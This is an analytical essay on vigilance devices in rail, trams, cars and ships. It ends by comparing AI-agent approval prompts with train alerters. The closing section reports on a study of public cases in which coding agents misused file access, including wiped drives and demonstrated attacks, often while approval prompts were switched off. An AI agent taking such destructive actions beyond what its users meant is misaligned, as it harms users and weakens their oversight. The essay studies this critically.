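The Federal Railroad Administration issued its warning in November 2015. It believed the 2012 rule already prohibited such resets, because a reset under the rule depends on the engineer moving the horn handle, not on the horn sounding. But the rule would not apply to older locomotives until 2017. Union Pacific had already modified all 40 locomotives in the faulty series, which were more than 20 years old. The agency knew of no others with the fault, but advised every freight railroad to check.

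The original wiring made some sense if its designers assumed that engineers sounded the horn by hand, since a blast was then good evidence that someone in the cab had moved. Once the sequencer could sound the horn automatically, a blast was no longer good evidence of this, but it still reset the alerter. Whenever a railway automates one of the driver's tasks, it needs to check whether a safety device still counts that task as driver activity.

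### Two agencies disagree about a sleeping crew

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* concludes that both members of the southbound crew had fallen asleep, and attributes this to the engineer's inadequately treated sleep apnoea, the conductor's irregular shifts and the time of night. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2014-10* describes fatigue as "not probable" for either of them.

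The two agencies used different evidence. The regulator ran each person's work history for the previous ten days through a computer model of fatigue. The model uses default settings when an employee provides no information about sleep, as happened here because the crew had died. A seemingly reasonable shift pattern can therefore produce a good score for somebody whose sleep apnoea wakes them all night. The same method rated fatigue as probable for the engineer of the northbound train, who was awake enough to notice the approaching headlights. The NTSB's medical evidence makes its explanation more convincing, although a sleep disorder and a time of day when people tend to be sleepy don't establish that somebody was asleep at a particular moment.

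Someone turned off the horn sequencer after the crossing, less than a minute before the collision. The engineer may have been awake then and missed the signals for another reason, he may have fallen asleep immediately afterwards, or he may have woken just long enough to complete a familiar task, as the people in the Marburg chamber did. The recorder data fit all three explanations. At Anding, where the crew had also died, the NTSB said it could not determine without a voice recorder in the cab whether distraction had contributed along with fatigue.

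## Trials of devices meant to be harder to answer by reflex

Aboukhalil repeats anecdotal reports of engineers who, asleep in bed at home, move a hand as if to press an alerter's button. When the NTSB asked in 1999 for an alerter that nobody could reset by reflex, it assumed that giving the operator a better task would solve the problem. A few researchers have tried to design such a task, while others have dropped the task and used a camera to monitor the driver's eyes. Nobody has yet shown that either approach prevents collisions.

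### Irregular timing

The simplest change is to vary the interval so that drivers can't learn it. If Peter and colleagues were right that a drowsy driver's nervous system learns to rouse itself in time with the Sifa, an irregular timer should disrupt that rhythm.

Varying the warning interval at random would only work if the device ignored early presses. Suppose the interval varies between 20 and 60 seconds, and any press restarts it. A driver who presses every 15 seconds, as many Sifa drivers already do, will never get a warning. If only a press after the signal counts, the driver has to notice the signal each time, but the response is still the same press. If the engineer at Sugar Valley did answer his alerter's light in his sleep, he could have done so whenever it came on.

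Few studies, if any, have directly tested random timing on drowsy drivers. The closest is a simulator study by Ozdemir and colleagues, which played unfamiliar tones at random, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Browse Research*. Busy engineers missed some of those tones, so a railway that braked for every missed random signal would probably stop some trains whose drivers were busy working.

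### Counting only real control movements

Another remedy is to let ordinary driving reset the timer, as American alerters now do. Rohter and Jacobius (1990), in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System*, tested an early version in a full-size simulator. The timer reset when the engineer moved the throttle or a brake, sounded the horn or bell, or dropped sand on the rails. An older alerter in the same simulator had reset at any touch, and an engineer could defeat it with an electrical short to the seat.

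The new device also had a foot pedal. A light push rang the bell and reset the alerter, a firmer one blew the horn as well, and a full push applied the emergency brake. The pedal freed the engineer's hands, but it also let the engineer reset the alerter with a small movement of one foot.

Sixteen freight engineers each drove a simulated 112-car train over a familiar route four times, twice on each of two days. They had the device on one day and not on the other. The researchers had wanted to test some of them straight after a shift, but the engineers' reading of the law on working hours ruled this out. "Unrested" therefore meant at least four hours of work or simulator driving beforehand. The average scores, in per cent, covered braking, use of the throttle, forces within the train and signals at road crossings:

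| | With the device | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Unrested | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| All runs | 79.8 | 80.5 |

The device made no visible difference to the driving. But the unrested engineers without it had the highest average of all, so they were probably not tired enough for any alerter to help. Engineers triggered more first-stage alarms when unrested, which suggests they moved the controls less often. No engineer let the alarm run for the 23 seconds that would have applied the penalty brake.

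The emergency pedal had no real test either. Rohter and Jacobius staged a possible head-on collision at the entrance to a yard, but every engineer arrived too slowly to be surprised.

Engineers can also move the controls the wrong way. Stein, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Monitoring Engineer Fatigue (MEFA)*, cite a deadly accident at Macdona, Texas, in 2004, in which a mentally fatigued engineer sped up when he should have slowed down. His use of the controls kept resetting the alerter, so it never sounded.

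Stein and colleagues proposed software that would compare the engineer's actions with what the operating rules require at that point on the line. The idea is attractive because the correct response would then depend on the track ahead. But the project ended in March 2019, well short of its planned 12 months, and had worked through only one rule, for a yellow flag beside the track. The team had planned to test the system on people acting tired, but ended up recommending tests with engineers who were actually tired, because software developed with actors might fail in service.

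### A task that needs thought

A cognitive alerter gives the driver a small mental task. If the right answer changes each time, the driver has to work it out instead of relying on a practised movement.

In *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers*, Dattel, Popkin and Pollard (2002) compared a conventional locomotive alerter with a simple cognitive task in four university students. Each student did vigilance tasks throughout one day session and one night session, lasting four or eight hours, with the alerter in one session and the cognitive task in the other. With the cognitive task, students had their eyes closed less of the time at night and reacted faster by day.

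The result is encouraging but very weak. Each student used only one of the devices at night, so the night comparison was between different people, probably two against two. One student who had slept badly the day before could have produced the whole difference. The students also lacked the years of practice that make a locomotive engineer's response automatic.

This was the first of three planned phases, and results from the other two are hard to trace. Popkin and Pollard worked at the Volpe Center, the US transport department's research centre. Aboukhalil wrote in 2006 that tests in the centre's research programme had found alternative alerters ineffective on their own, partly because they were not designed for a locomotive cab. His examples were a head-movement sensor and an eyelid monitor, so the finding may not have covered the cognitive alerter.

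Whether a mental task continues to require thought depends on its design. An engineer who answered one question a minute would answer 480 in an eight-hour shift, roughly the amount of practice that made Fisk and Schneider's detection task automatic. If the same prompt always needed the same answer, the engineer could be answering automatically within days.

Changing the answers should slow the development of a reflex, but the driver then has to think about each one. Reading a question and choosing an answer might take three seconds, during which the driver isn't watching the line and a train at 160 km/h covers about 130 metres. Asking less often would reduce the interruption but leave a sleeping driver undetected for longer.

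### How a camera measures closed eyes

An eye-closure monitor avoids this problem because the driver doesn't have to answer anything. The usual measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed over one to several minutes. It is meant to detect slow droops of the eyelids rather than blinks. According to Aboukhalil, a 1994 study linked higher values to worse driving in a simulator, and a 1998 study found that they predicted lapses in vigilance.

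The monitors that Aboukhalil studied shine infrared light at the face, alternating between two wavelengths. Skin reflects both about equally, but the inside of the eye absorbs more of one than of the other. When the software subtracts one image from the next, most of the face cancels out and open pupils remain as bright spots. If there are no bright spots, the monitor records the eyes as closed.

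The alarm threshold determines how long a driver can sleep before the alarm sounds. If eye closure is averaged over one minute, a threshold of 12 per cent corresponds to about 7 seconds of closed eyes, or 320 metres of travel at 160 km/h. A threshold of 30 per cent corresponds to 18 seconds, so a single 15-second microsleep would not set off the alarm if the driver's eyes had been open for the rest of the minute.

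A low threshold risked false alarms because the monitor could not distinguish closed eyes from a head turned out of view, and locomotive engineers look away a lot. Aboukhalil estimated that a fully awake engineer would have a reading of around 15 per cent, above the 12 per cent at which the manufacturer wanted the full alarm to sound.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer missed sleepers

To find a better setting, Aboukhalil simulated 600 eight-hour overnight freight trips, with the engineer falling asleep on about one in six. He compared an activity monitor (an ordinary alerter), an eye monitor and a combination that gave a warning only when both agreed. Each cell below shows the number of false first-stage warnings an hour, followed by the share of sleeping time during which the warning was on.

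| Eye monitor's first threshold | Activity monitor | Eye monitor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 / 0.64 | 3,092 / 0.99 | 36 / 0.64 |
| 30% | 42 / 0.61 | 143 / 0.80 | 2 / 0.58 |
| 35% | 42 / 0.60 | 65 / 0.76 | under 1 / 0.55 |
| 50% | 42 / 0.61 | 14 / 0.48 | under 1 / 0.43 |

At 10 per cent, the eye monitor detected nearly all the sleep but gave a false warning almost every second. At 30 per cent, it still detected sleep better than the activity monitor but gave more than three times as many false warnings. The two monitors combined gave only 2 false warnings an hour and detected sleep almost as well as the activity monitor alone, but they took 31 seconds on average to warn a sleeping driver, compared with 12 for the eye monitor alone.

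Sleep was rare in the simulation, with one episode in six trips, or 48 hours of driving, so even a modest false-alarm rate would produce many false warnings per episode. The activity monitor would give about 2,000, the eye monitor at 30 per cent nearly 6,900, and the combination 96. The activity monitor's rate, roughly 40 an hour, is at least plausible, since two passenger engineers who counted their own alerts recorded 41 in 75 minutes, or about 33 an hour.

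The simulation leaves out habitual resetting of the alerter, the most important behaviour here, because its engineers, once asleep, stayed asleep until the brakes came on. A real engineer who reset the alerter by habit would keep the activity monitor from triggering. The combined system would then not trigger either, even if the camera had detected closed eyes, because it triggers only when both monitors do.

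Aboukhalil would answer that engineers are less likely to develop the habit if they get 2 warnings an hour instead of 42. That seems reasonable, but he acknowledged that nobody knew how low the false alarm rate had to be. The simulation also used the eye monitor's performance on a test bench in darkness, which the monitor would not match in a moving cab in daylight.

### Engineers who don't sit still

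Twenty years later, cameras and software are much better, but engineers still move around. Dunn, Miller and colleagues tested two systems for the Federal Railroad Administration between 2022 and 2024 and reported the results in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (2026). Nine passenger engineers drove a dull simulated night route, about two hours in each direction. A single fixed camera monitored all nine, and five of them also wore eye-tracking glasses.

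The camera often lost the engineers' faces when they stood up or leaned back, once for more than four minutes. Tired engineers tend to stand up to stay awake, so the camera is most likely to lose them when the railway most needs the data. It also couldn't distinguish a tracking failure from an engineer who had collapsed out of view, and even a simple dead man's pedal is supposed to detect a collapse.

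Across the nine engineers, the camera system recorded 5 eye closures and 64 spells of seeming not to look at the track that lasted longer than 10 seconds. The count of 64 is doubtful because pupil tracking was poor for more than half of every session, and the five engineers with glasses accounted for 58 of the spells. Dunn and colleagues suspected that infrared lights on the glasses had interfered with the camera.

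The glasses also had faults. They recorded one engineer's eyes as closed for 199 seconds, but the video showed that the glasses had only slipped. For the five people who used both systems, the glasses recorded 14 closures of more than 10 seconds and the camera only 3. Gaps in both sets of data may explain part of the difference, but a railway could hardly rely on such data to decide when to brake a train.

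These event counts don't show what share of sleepy moments the systems caught or what share of alarms were false. To calculate these, the researchers would have needed an independent measure of sleepiness, such as an EEG, recorded at the same time. They concluded that neither system was ready for use in real cabs. Using several cameras would probably solve much of the tracking problem, but it would cost more.

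### Guardian on the Croydon trams

Cameras are easier to use in a tram cab, because the driver mostly stays seated. After the Croydon derailment of 2016, London chose Guardian, a camera system made by Seeing Machines. The specification had called for a device that alerted the driver at regular intervals, as a rival product did. But in a draft decision of July 2017, Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, preferred Guardian because it monitored the driver constantly and prompted them only when needed.

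Guardian went into the trams that October. When it detects drowsiness or distraction, it sounds an alarm and then vibrates the seat, but it doesn't apply the brakes. Stewart (2020), writing for ORR, Britain's rail regulator, explained why. Guardian had no formal safety rating, so the operators could not have obtained certification for a braking system that relied on it. Guardian could also classify careful driving as inattention, for example when a driver took a long look away from the track ahead to watch a hazard in a busy street. Trams at 13 high-risk places brake automatically if they are going too fast, whatever state the driver is in.

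The operator recorded 382 fatigue events between April 2018 and February 2019, and 167 between April 2019 and January 2020. The second period was a month shorter, so the monthly rate fell by about 52 per cent. (Stewart's letter gives a reduction of 44 per cent, but 167 is 44 per cent of 382, so somebody may have confused what remained with what had gone.)

It isn't clear what caused the fall. Between the two periods, the operator used Guardian's data to redesign drivers' work schedules, so drivers may have been less tired. They may also have learned which movements set off the alarm. There was no comparison group, and Guardian itself produced the counts used to judge its success, so neither total includes drowsy drivers it missed. ORR accepted the figures as showing that the operator could "reliably detect driver attention state", but a count of alarms can't show this without some record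 of what the system missed.

The operator also reported that hazard braking caused by driver error, which it called the greatest contributor to passenger harm on its network, fell by 52 per cent. This figure is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how the camera classified drivers' eyes. But the operator had also made other changes, including automatic speed warnings and better signs, so the whole drop can't be attributed to Guardian.

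More recently, Seeing Machines' *Croydon Tramlink & Guardian* reported an 86 per cent fall in fatigue-related events since 2017. The company sells Guardian, and its figure has the same problem if it also comes from the device's own alarms. The paper also reports that the programme uncovered undiagnosed medical conditions in drivers, including sleep apnoea and diabetes. This may matter as much as the alarms, because treating a driver's sleep apnoea could prevent far more dozing than waking the driver each time they doze.

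Edinburgh's tram operator is trying a wearable device instead. Railway Gazette's *Tram driver fatigue monitoring device* describes five sensors that track signs such as heart rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature. The device learns each wearer's normal readings and gives a colour-coded alert when new readings differ from them. According to UKTram's *Wearable technology to tackle fatigue in Light Rail*, the device is entering operational testing.

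The Engineer reported that an assessment by the Light Rail Safety and Standards Board found the device's algorithms to be 98 per cent accurate. That figure alone is a weak guide to how the device would perform on a shift. If drivers were fatigued for only 2 per cent of the time, a device that never raised an alarm would also be right 98 per cent of the time. And if the device checked an alert driver once a minute and was wrong in 2 per cent of cases, it would raise about ten false alarms in eight hours.

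### What drivers object to

Engineers in the American study liked the fixed camera because it was small and they didn't have to do anything. They disliked the glasses, which were uncomfortable and had to fit tightly. Dunn and colleagues warned that cameras may still raise privacy concerns, because drivers fear reprisals from managers if a recording shows them breaking a rule.

*Eyes on the Tracks* (Rietveld, 2024) explored these worries in focus groups with four Dutch train drivers and four office employees. The drivers weren't always convinced that eye monitoring would improve much on the dead man's pedal. Some used the pedal to judge their own alertness, a benefit separate from showing others that they were alert. They took pride in staying attentive and did not want a device to take over that skill. They also distrusted any measurement of individual drivers, because managers might use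 it in incident investigations or performance reviews.

One suggestion was not to store the data. This would protect drivers, but it would also have prevented the Croydon operator from redesigning its work schedules, which may be the most useful thing it did with Guardian. A railway could perhaps keep only group totals for planning schedules and let drivers see their own records privately, although it would then struggle to spot a driver who needs medical help. In Croydon, Guardian's alerts reach the operator almost immediately through a data centre in Arizona. Seeing Machines (2026) reports that drivers there have become much more accepting of the system, but drivers may not tell their employer or its supplier what they think if doing so could harm them.

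### Closed eyes and absent thoughts

A camera seems better than a harder task for detecting sleep. It gives the driver no extra work, and the driver can't satisfy it by moving a foot between microsleeps. Its errors are mostly technical, and better cameras should reduce them. A harder task interrupts the driver all day to catch a rare event, and any simplification that makes it less annoying also makes it easier to answer by habit.

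The camera loses most of its advantage when the driver is awake but thinking about something else. A driver can look at a red signal without taking it in, and the camera will record the same gaze as an attentive driver's. A mental task might do better, but a driver can solve a puzzle on a screen and still miss the signal outside. The approach Stein and colleagues proposed comes closest to checking for this kind of inattention, because it compares what the driver does with what the line requires. At the most dangerous places, automatic braking like Croydon's is more dependable than any of these devices.

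None of these trials measured whether a device reduced collisions or signals passed at danger. Collisions are too rare for a small trial to show a difference, but signals passed at danger are more common, and Rietveld found that evidence that a device had prevented them would help win drivers over. British tramways could provide a comparable test. ORR describes several of them as well advanced in fitting speed control and driver attentiveness systems. If operators fitted the attentiveness system to some randomly chosen trams months before the others, they could compare hazard braking and speeding in the two groups without relying on the device's own count of tired drivers.

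## Periodic checks on drivers of partly automated cars and on ships' officers

Many cars are now partly automated. They can keep to their lane and hold their distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake. This leaves the driver with very little to do, which seems to make people drowsy. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) had 28 people drive a simulated car for an hour and supervise an automated one for another hour. While supervising, they had their eyes closed for more of the time than while driving, and had more of the alpha and theta brain activity that comes with fatigue. These signs increased over the hour in both tasks.

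Carmakers check the driver's hands, eyes or both. A hand on the wheel is little better evidence of attention than a foot on a pedal. Eye tracking by camera is better evidence, but in one fatal crash the camera system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds.

### What a wheel sensor measures

In the older check, a sensor in the steering system measures torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the wheel. A slight turn resets a timer. If the timer runs out, the car shows a message, then sounds an alarm, and finally slows down.

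The torque sensor may miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and it can detect steering from a driver who is looking at something else. After a crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB concluded that torque was a poor measure of the driver's engagement, because driving is mainly a visual task.

A crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018 shows how long a driver could go between touches. A Tesla Model S was following another vehicle on a motorway with its Autopilot system switched on. The vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine, and the Tesla sped up and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) sets out the warnings that applied above 45 mph on such a road:

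- After 3 minutes without detectable torque, or 2 minutes if there was no vehicle ahead, a visual warning appeared.
- 15 seconds later an alarm sounded.
- 10 seconds after that it sounded again.
- 5 seconds later it sounded a third time and the car began to brake to a stop.

At 65 mph, a driver behind another vehicle could therefore travel three and a quarter miles before the first warning, and another half mile before the car started to slow. An American locomotive alerter requires a sign of activity every two thirds of a mile.

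Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the journey, and the sensor detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds of that. In the last 13 minutes 48 seconds, it detected them for 51 seconds, and the car displayed four visual warnings. Only the first warning lasted long enough to trigger the alarm, so the driver must have responded to the other three within 15 seconds.

For the final 3 minutes 41 seconds the sensor detected nothing. No warning was due, because traffic had slowed the car below 25 mph, and at that speed warnings began only after 10 minutes. (Tesla had cut this to 2 minutes by 2019.) The driver said he had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. This may be true, since the sensor could have missed such a light touch. But he said he never saw the fire engine, which had been in plain view for 3 or 4 seconds, and he neither braked nor steered.

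### A month of reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to wheel checks. They lent Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Nearly all ended at the first stage, a silent message on the central screen, after 3 seconds on average.

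| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot | 9 | 1 |

In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough, but by the fourth week most went to drivers who had let go. The first and third rows together suggest that reminders to drivers with their hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

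The drivers had learned how long they could wait. In week 4 they took about as long to put a hand back on the wheel as in week 1, but took it off about a second sooner once the message had gone. Around the reminders, they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on things like phones and food. German train drivers usually released the Sifa pedal before any warning came, but these drivers seem to have waited for the first warning and used it as their cue, which takes even less effort because they didn't have to keep track of time.

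The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road for 77 per cent of the ten seconds before a first-stage reminder and for 56 per cent of the time it was showing, mostly because they were looking at the screen. Afterwards the figure rose to 74 per cent. At 65 mph a car covers nearly 90 metres during a 3-second reminder, and a driver who had been watching the road might spend much of that distance reading an instruction to turn the wheel.

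Escalating the warnings changed how drivers behaved. Escalated warnings became rarer, and so did lockouts, in which the car slowed down and Autopilot then stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip. Some drivers were hard to deter, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of losing it.

There is less evidence that escalation brought people's attention back to the road. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 33 per cent of the time before an escalated warning and 17 per cent after it, but the time they spent looking at the road fell from 62 per cent to 50. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers could code glances for only 30 of the 72 escalated warnings. Mueller argued, in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), published by the Insurance Institute for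 Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour but that better safeguards are needed to make drivers more attentive. That seems right, although the study had only 14 drivers and no comparison group, so its support for both points is limited.

A second IIHS study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo that also required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving unaided. The group with the newest version of the attention reminders was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time, even though the car checked for hands on the wheel. This doesn't show that the new reminders increased distraction, because the researchers had also started recruiting people who did more motorway driving.

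### The 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated Autopilot's checks for more than two years. In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model it had equipped with any version of Autopilot. The company conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis.

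Tesla changed the software remotely. It made the warning text larger on some models and moved it closer to the driver's line of sight. It also tightened the checks just after a driver switched on Autopilot, and near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to start the system with one pull of the stalk instead of two, which was meant to reduce confusion about whether the car was steering.

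NHTSA opened an inquiry the following April into whether this was enough. By May it had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, according to its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). In nine, the car hit something in its path. The other 11 involved either a skid on a slippery road or a driver who had accidentally cancelled the steering while the cruise control stayed on. When the agency tested the software with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. The single-pull option was off by default in recalled cars, and owners could switch it on or off.

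This is fair reason to doubt the remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy failed. Twenty crashes are weak evidence without the distance driven, and a test with the camera covered can't measure the camera's effect. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage and warning counts with and without the new software, the data a proper comparison would need.

### A camera that accepted a glance

Gaze monitoring comes much closer to checking supervision, since a driver who never looks at the road can't be supervising the car. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways at up to 80 mph, while a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the system warned drivers who had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. If they kept looking away, the warnings grew stronger and the car eventually braked.

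On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at nearly 75 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs where the Ford driver was looking in the last 5 seconds:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
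| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The driver was following directions to a charging station. Over 5 seconds, the car covered about 167 metres and he looked at the road for a total of one second. But a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count, so the system gave no warning. It classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

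He had also responded to every earlier check that investigators could trace. More than five minutes before the crash, the car had twice left hands-free mode and prompted him to hold the wheel, and both times he did so within 2 seconds. It warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds. Neither warning escalated, so he must have looked up each time. The NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking elsewhere.

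The escalating warnings brought the driver's eyes back to the road only briefly. A gaze check is harder to pass without attention than a wheel check, because looking at the road is part of driving. But when a glance as short as a fifth of a second is enough to pass, the check shows little more than that a driver heard the chime.

In Philadelphia eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing two people. The camera system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen for the last 5 seconds before the crash. Investigators concluded that she was impaired and had probably been using a phone. In their tests, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it. Ford had designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment.

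None of these studies compared wheel and gaze checks in otherwise similar cars, so there is no good figure for how much a camera adds. The NTSB considers Ford's use of both an improvement on checking wheel torque alone, which seems right. A camera in the Culver City car could have detected eyes off the road within seconds, whereas the torque check allowed minutes without a hand on the wheel.

### Giving the driver something to do

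A prompt might also help to keep a driver alert, even if the answer proves little. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, had 117 people watch a 45-minute video of an automated drive and report any oncoming car that crossed the centre line. They noticed fewer of these cars as time went on and took longer to respond. Performance declined less among participants who were occasionally asked general-knowledge questions, but not among those asked about the road scene.

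This is awkward for designers of cognitive alerters, because a question about the road seems the natural way to check that a driver is watching it. Mishler and Chen had noted that such questions compete with watching for hazards, since drivers must also search the scene for the answer. A quiz about capital cities leaves drivers' eyes free to watch the road, but it may be better at keeping them alert than at showing that they are. A trial with real cars and drivers older than these students would be worth running.

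Another approach is to let the driver do some of the steering. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver and the system steer together. Drivers used to shared steering are more willing to take the wheel in difficult situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Drivers then show they are responsive by doing part of the job, as engineers do when they reset an alerter by moving the throttle.

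### The rules in late 2026

The European Union has required a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction in new models since 2024 and in every new car, partly automated or not, since July 2026. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn after 3 seconds of looking away, and when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the 10-second limit, and none of his last three glances would have reset the count.

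The United States has no equivalent federal standard. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone, and asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. IIHS rates systems on similar points, but carmakers don't have to meet its criteria.

Carmakers have been moving from hands-on to hands-free driving, and from wheel sensors to cameras. Ford still checks steering-wheel torque as well as gaze when a driver leaves the approved roads or exceeds 80 mph. The Teslas in Mueller and colleagues' study had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not use them to monitor drivers. By the time of the recall, Tesla was using cabin cameras to do this.

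A few cars go further and let the driver look away. Mercedes-Benz began selling such a system in Germany in 2022, for use in slow motorway traffic. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers these systems, the driver may stop watching the road but must be able to take over when the car asks. The car has to confirm that the driver is able to do so from at least two signs within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate body movement. This requires less of the driver than BlueCruise does, but the signs are better evidence of what the system has to establish, which is only that somebody is awake and in the seat. Blinking is useful evidence because people don't do it out of habit while asleep.

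### A ship calls another officer

Ships' officers stand watch for hours, often alone at night with the autopilot steering. Since 2011 international rules have phased in a bridge navigational watch alarm on most seagoing merchant ships, which must be on whenever the ship is under way at sea. The International Maritime Organization's performance standard of 2002 sets out how it works:

- The master chooses an interval of between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't press a reset button in that time, a light flashes on the bridge.
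- 15 seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge.
- 15 seconds after that it sounds where the master or a back-up officer can hear it.
- 90 seconds later it sounds for other crew members too. Larger ships may allow up to 3 minutes for this step, to give the back-up officer time to reach the bridge.

A ship at 15 knots can travel nearly 6 kilometres between the officer's last press and the call to a colleague with the longest interval, and about 1.6 kilometres with the shortest. These distances would be far too long on a railway. At sea, they are easier to accept in open water than in a narrow channel.

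The alarm calls a colleague instead of stopping the ship. A large ship takes a long way to stop and then drifts, which can be more dangerous than carrying on. Unlike most trains, a ship also usually has somebody else on board who can take over. When the officer misses a press, that person can go to the bridge and see whether the officer has collapsed, fallen asleep or been busy with the radio.

The standard addresses some of the pedal's problems. Holding the button down doesn't extend the interval, and reset buttons must be where an officer can keep a proper lookout. But an officer at the window can still press one without looking out, and the alarm can be switched off. In March 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground in the Farne Islands, off north-east England, while its watch officer was asleep and the alarm was off.

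The cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland in February 2015. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer, alone on the bridge, had been drinking and was no longer paying attention to the ship's course. The bridge watch alarm was off, but a separate watch alarm on the radar had sounded every six minutes, and the officer could reset it without leaving his chair. Even if the bridge alarm had been on, it would have alerted the master only if the officer had failed to acknowledge it.

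## Human approval of decisions made by software and AI agents

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents show an approval prompt before some of these actions and continue only once the user clicks to accept. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined.

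Answering an approval prompt resembles pressing an alerter's button. Users may do it dozens of times in a session, nearly always with the same answer and often while thinking about something else. But a user who clicks "approve" ought to have looked at the particular action and decided that it should happen, whereas a driver who releases a Sifa pedal has nothing to judge.

### What a thoughtless answer sets off

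A user who approves a request by habit lets the agent delete a folder or send an email, whereas a drowsy driver who releases the pedal by habit only lets the train continue as it would have without the device. The closest railway equivalent to agent approval is Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS), whose button cancels braking prompted by a condition ahead, such as a caution signal.

| Scheme | If the person does nothing | If the person responds without thinking |
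|---|---|---|
| Sifa or alerter | The train brakes | The train carries on as before |
| AWS at a red signal | The train brakes | The driver cancels the braking and may pass the signal |
| Approval prompt | The agent waits | The action goes ahead |
| Automatic approval, with a chance to interrupt | The action goes ahead | – |

An agent that asks for approval with an ordinary prompt waits for an answer, so a user who doesn't respond only delays the work. But users can usually switch the prompts off and watch the agent instead, ready to interrupt it. The agent then continues unless stopped, and a user who walks away has in effect approved whatever it does in the meantime. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent from 2025, had a "watch mode" that worked more like a train's vigilance device. On sensitive sites such as email, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

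An approval prompt has one advantage over a pedal because the answer can be wrong, like a press on a 3 in the test by Manly and colleagues. Accepting a harmful command is a visible mistake if somebody knows the command was harmful. But harmful commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than threes were in that test, which should make users more likely to accept them.

### Reports of damaged files

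*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive. The rest described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses with no known damage.

User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports, or 36 per cent. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had contained too little information for the user. A few reports are in both groups.

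The users in the 80 cases were not clicking reflexively, because they had switched the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues explain that the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These cases are therefore closer to a driver putting a brick on a pedal than to a half-asleep driver pressing a button. They suggest that too many prompts lead people to turn them off altogether.

Paying attention might not have helped users with the 31 uninformative prompts. One showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a user could have read the whole command and still not known what it would do.

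The reports can't show how often review fails, because a user who spots a bad command and refuses it has nothing to report. Failed review was also only one of several causes. Zhong and colleagues found mistakes by the language model in 168 reports and failures of the software that runs the model's commands in 218.

### How often users say yes

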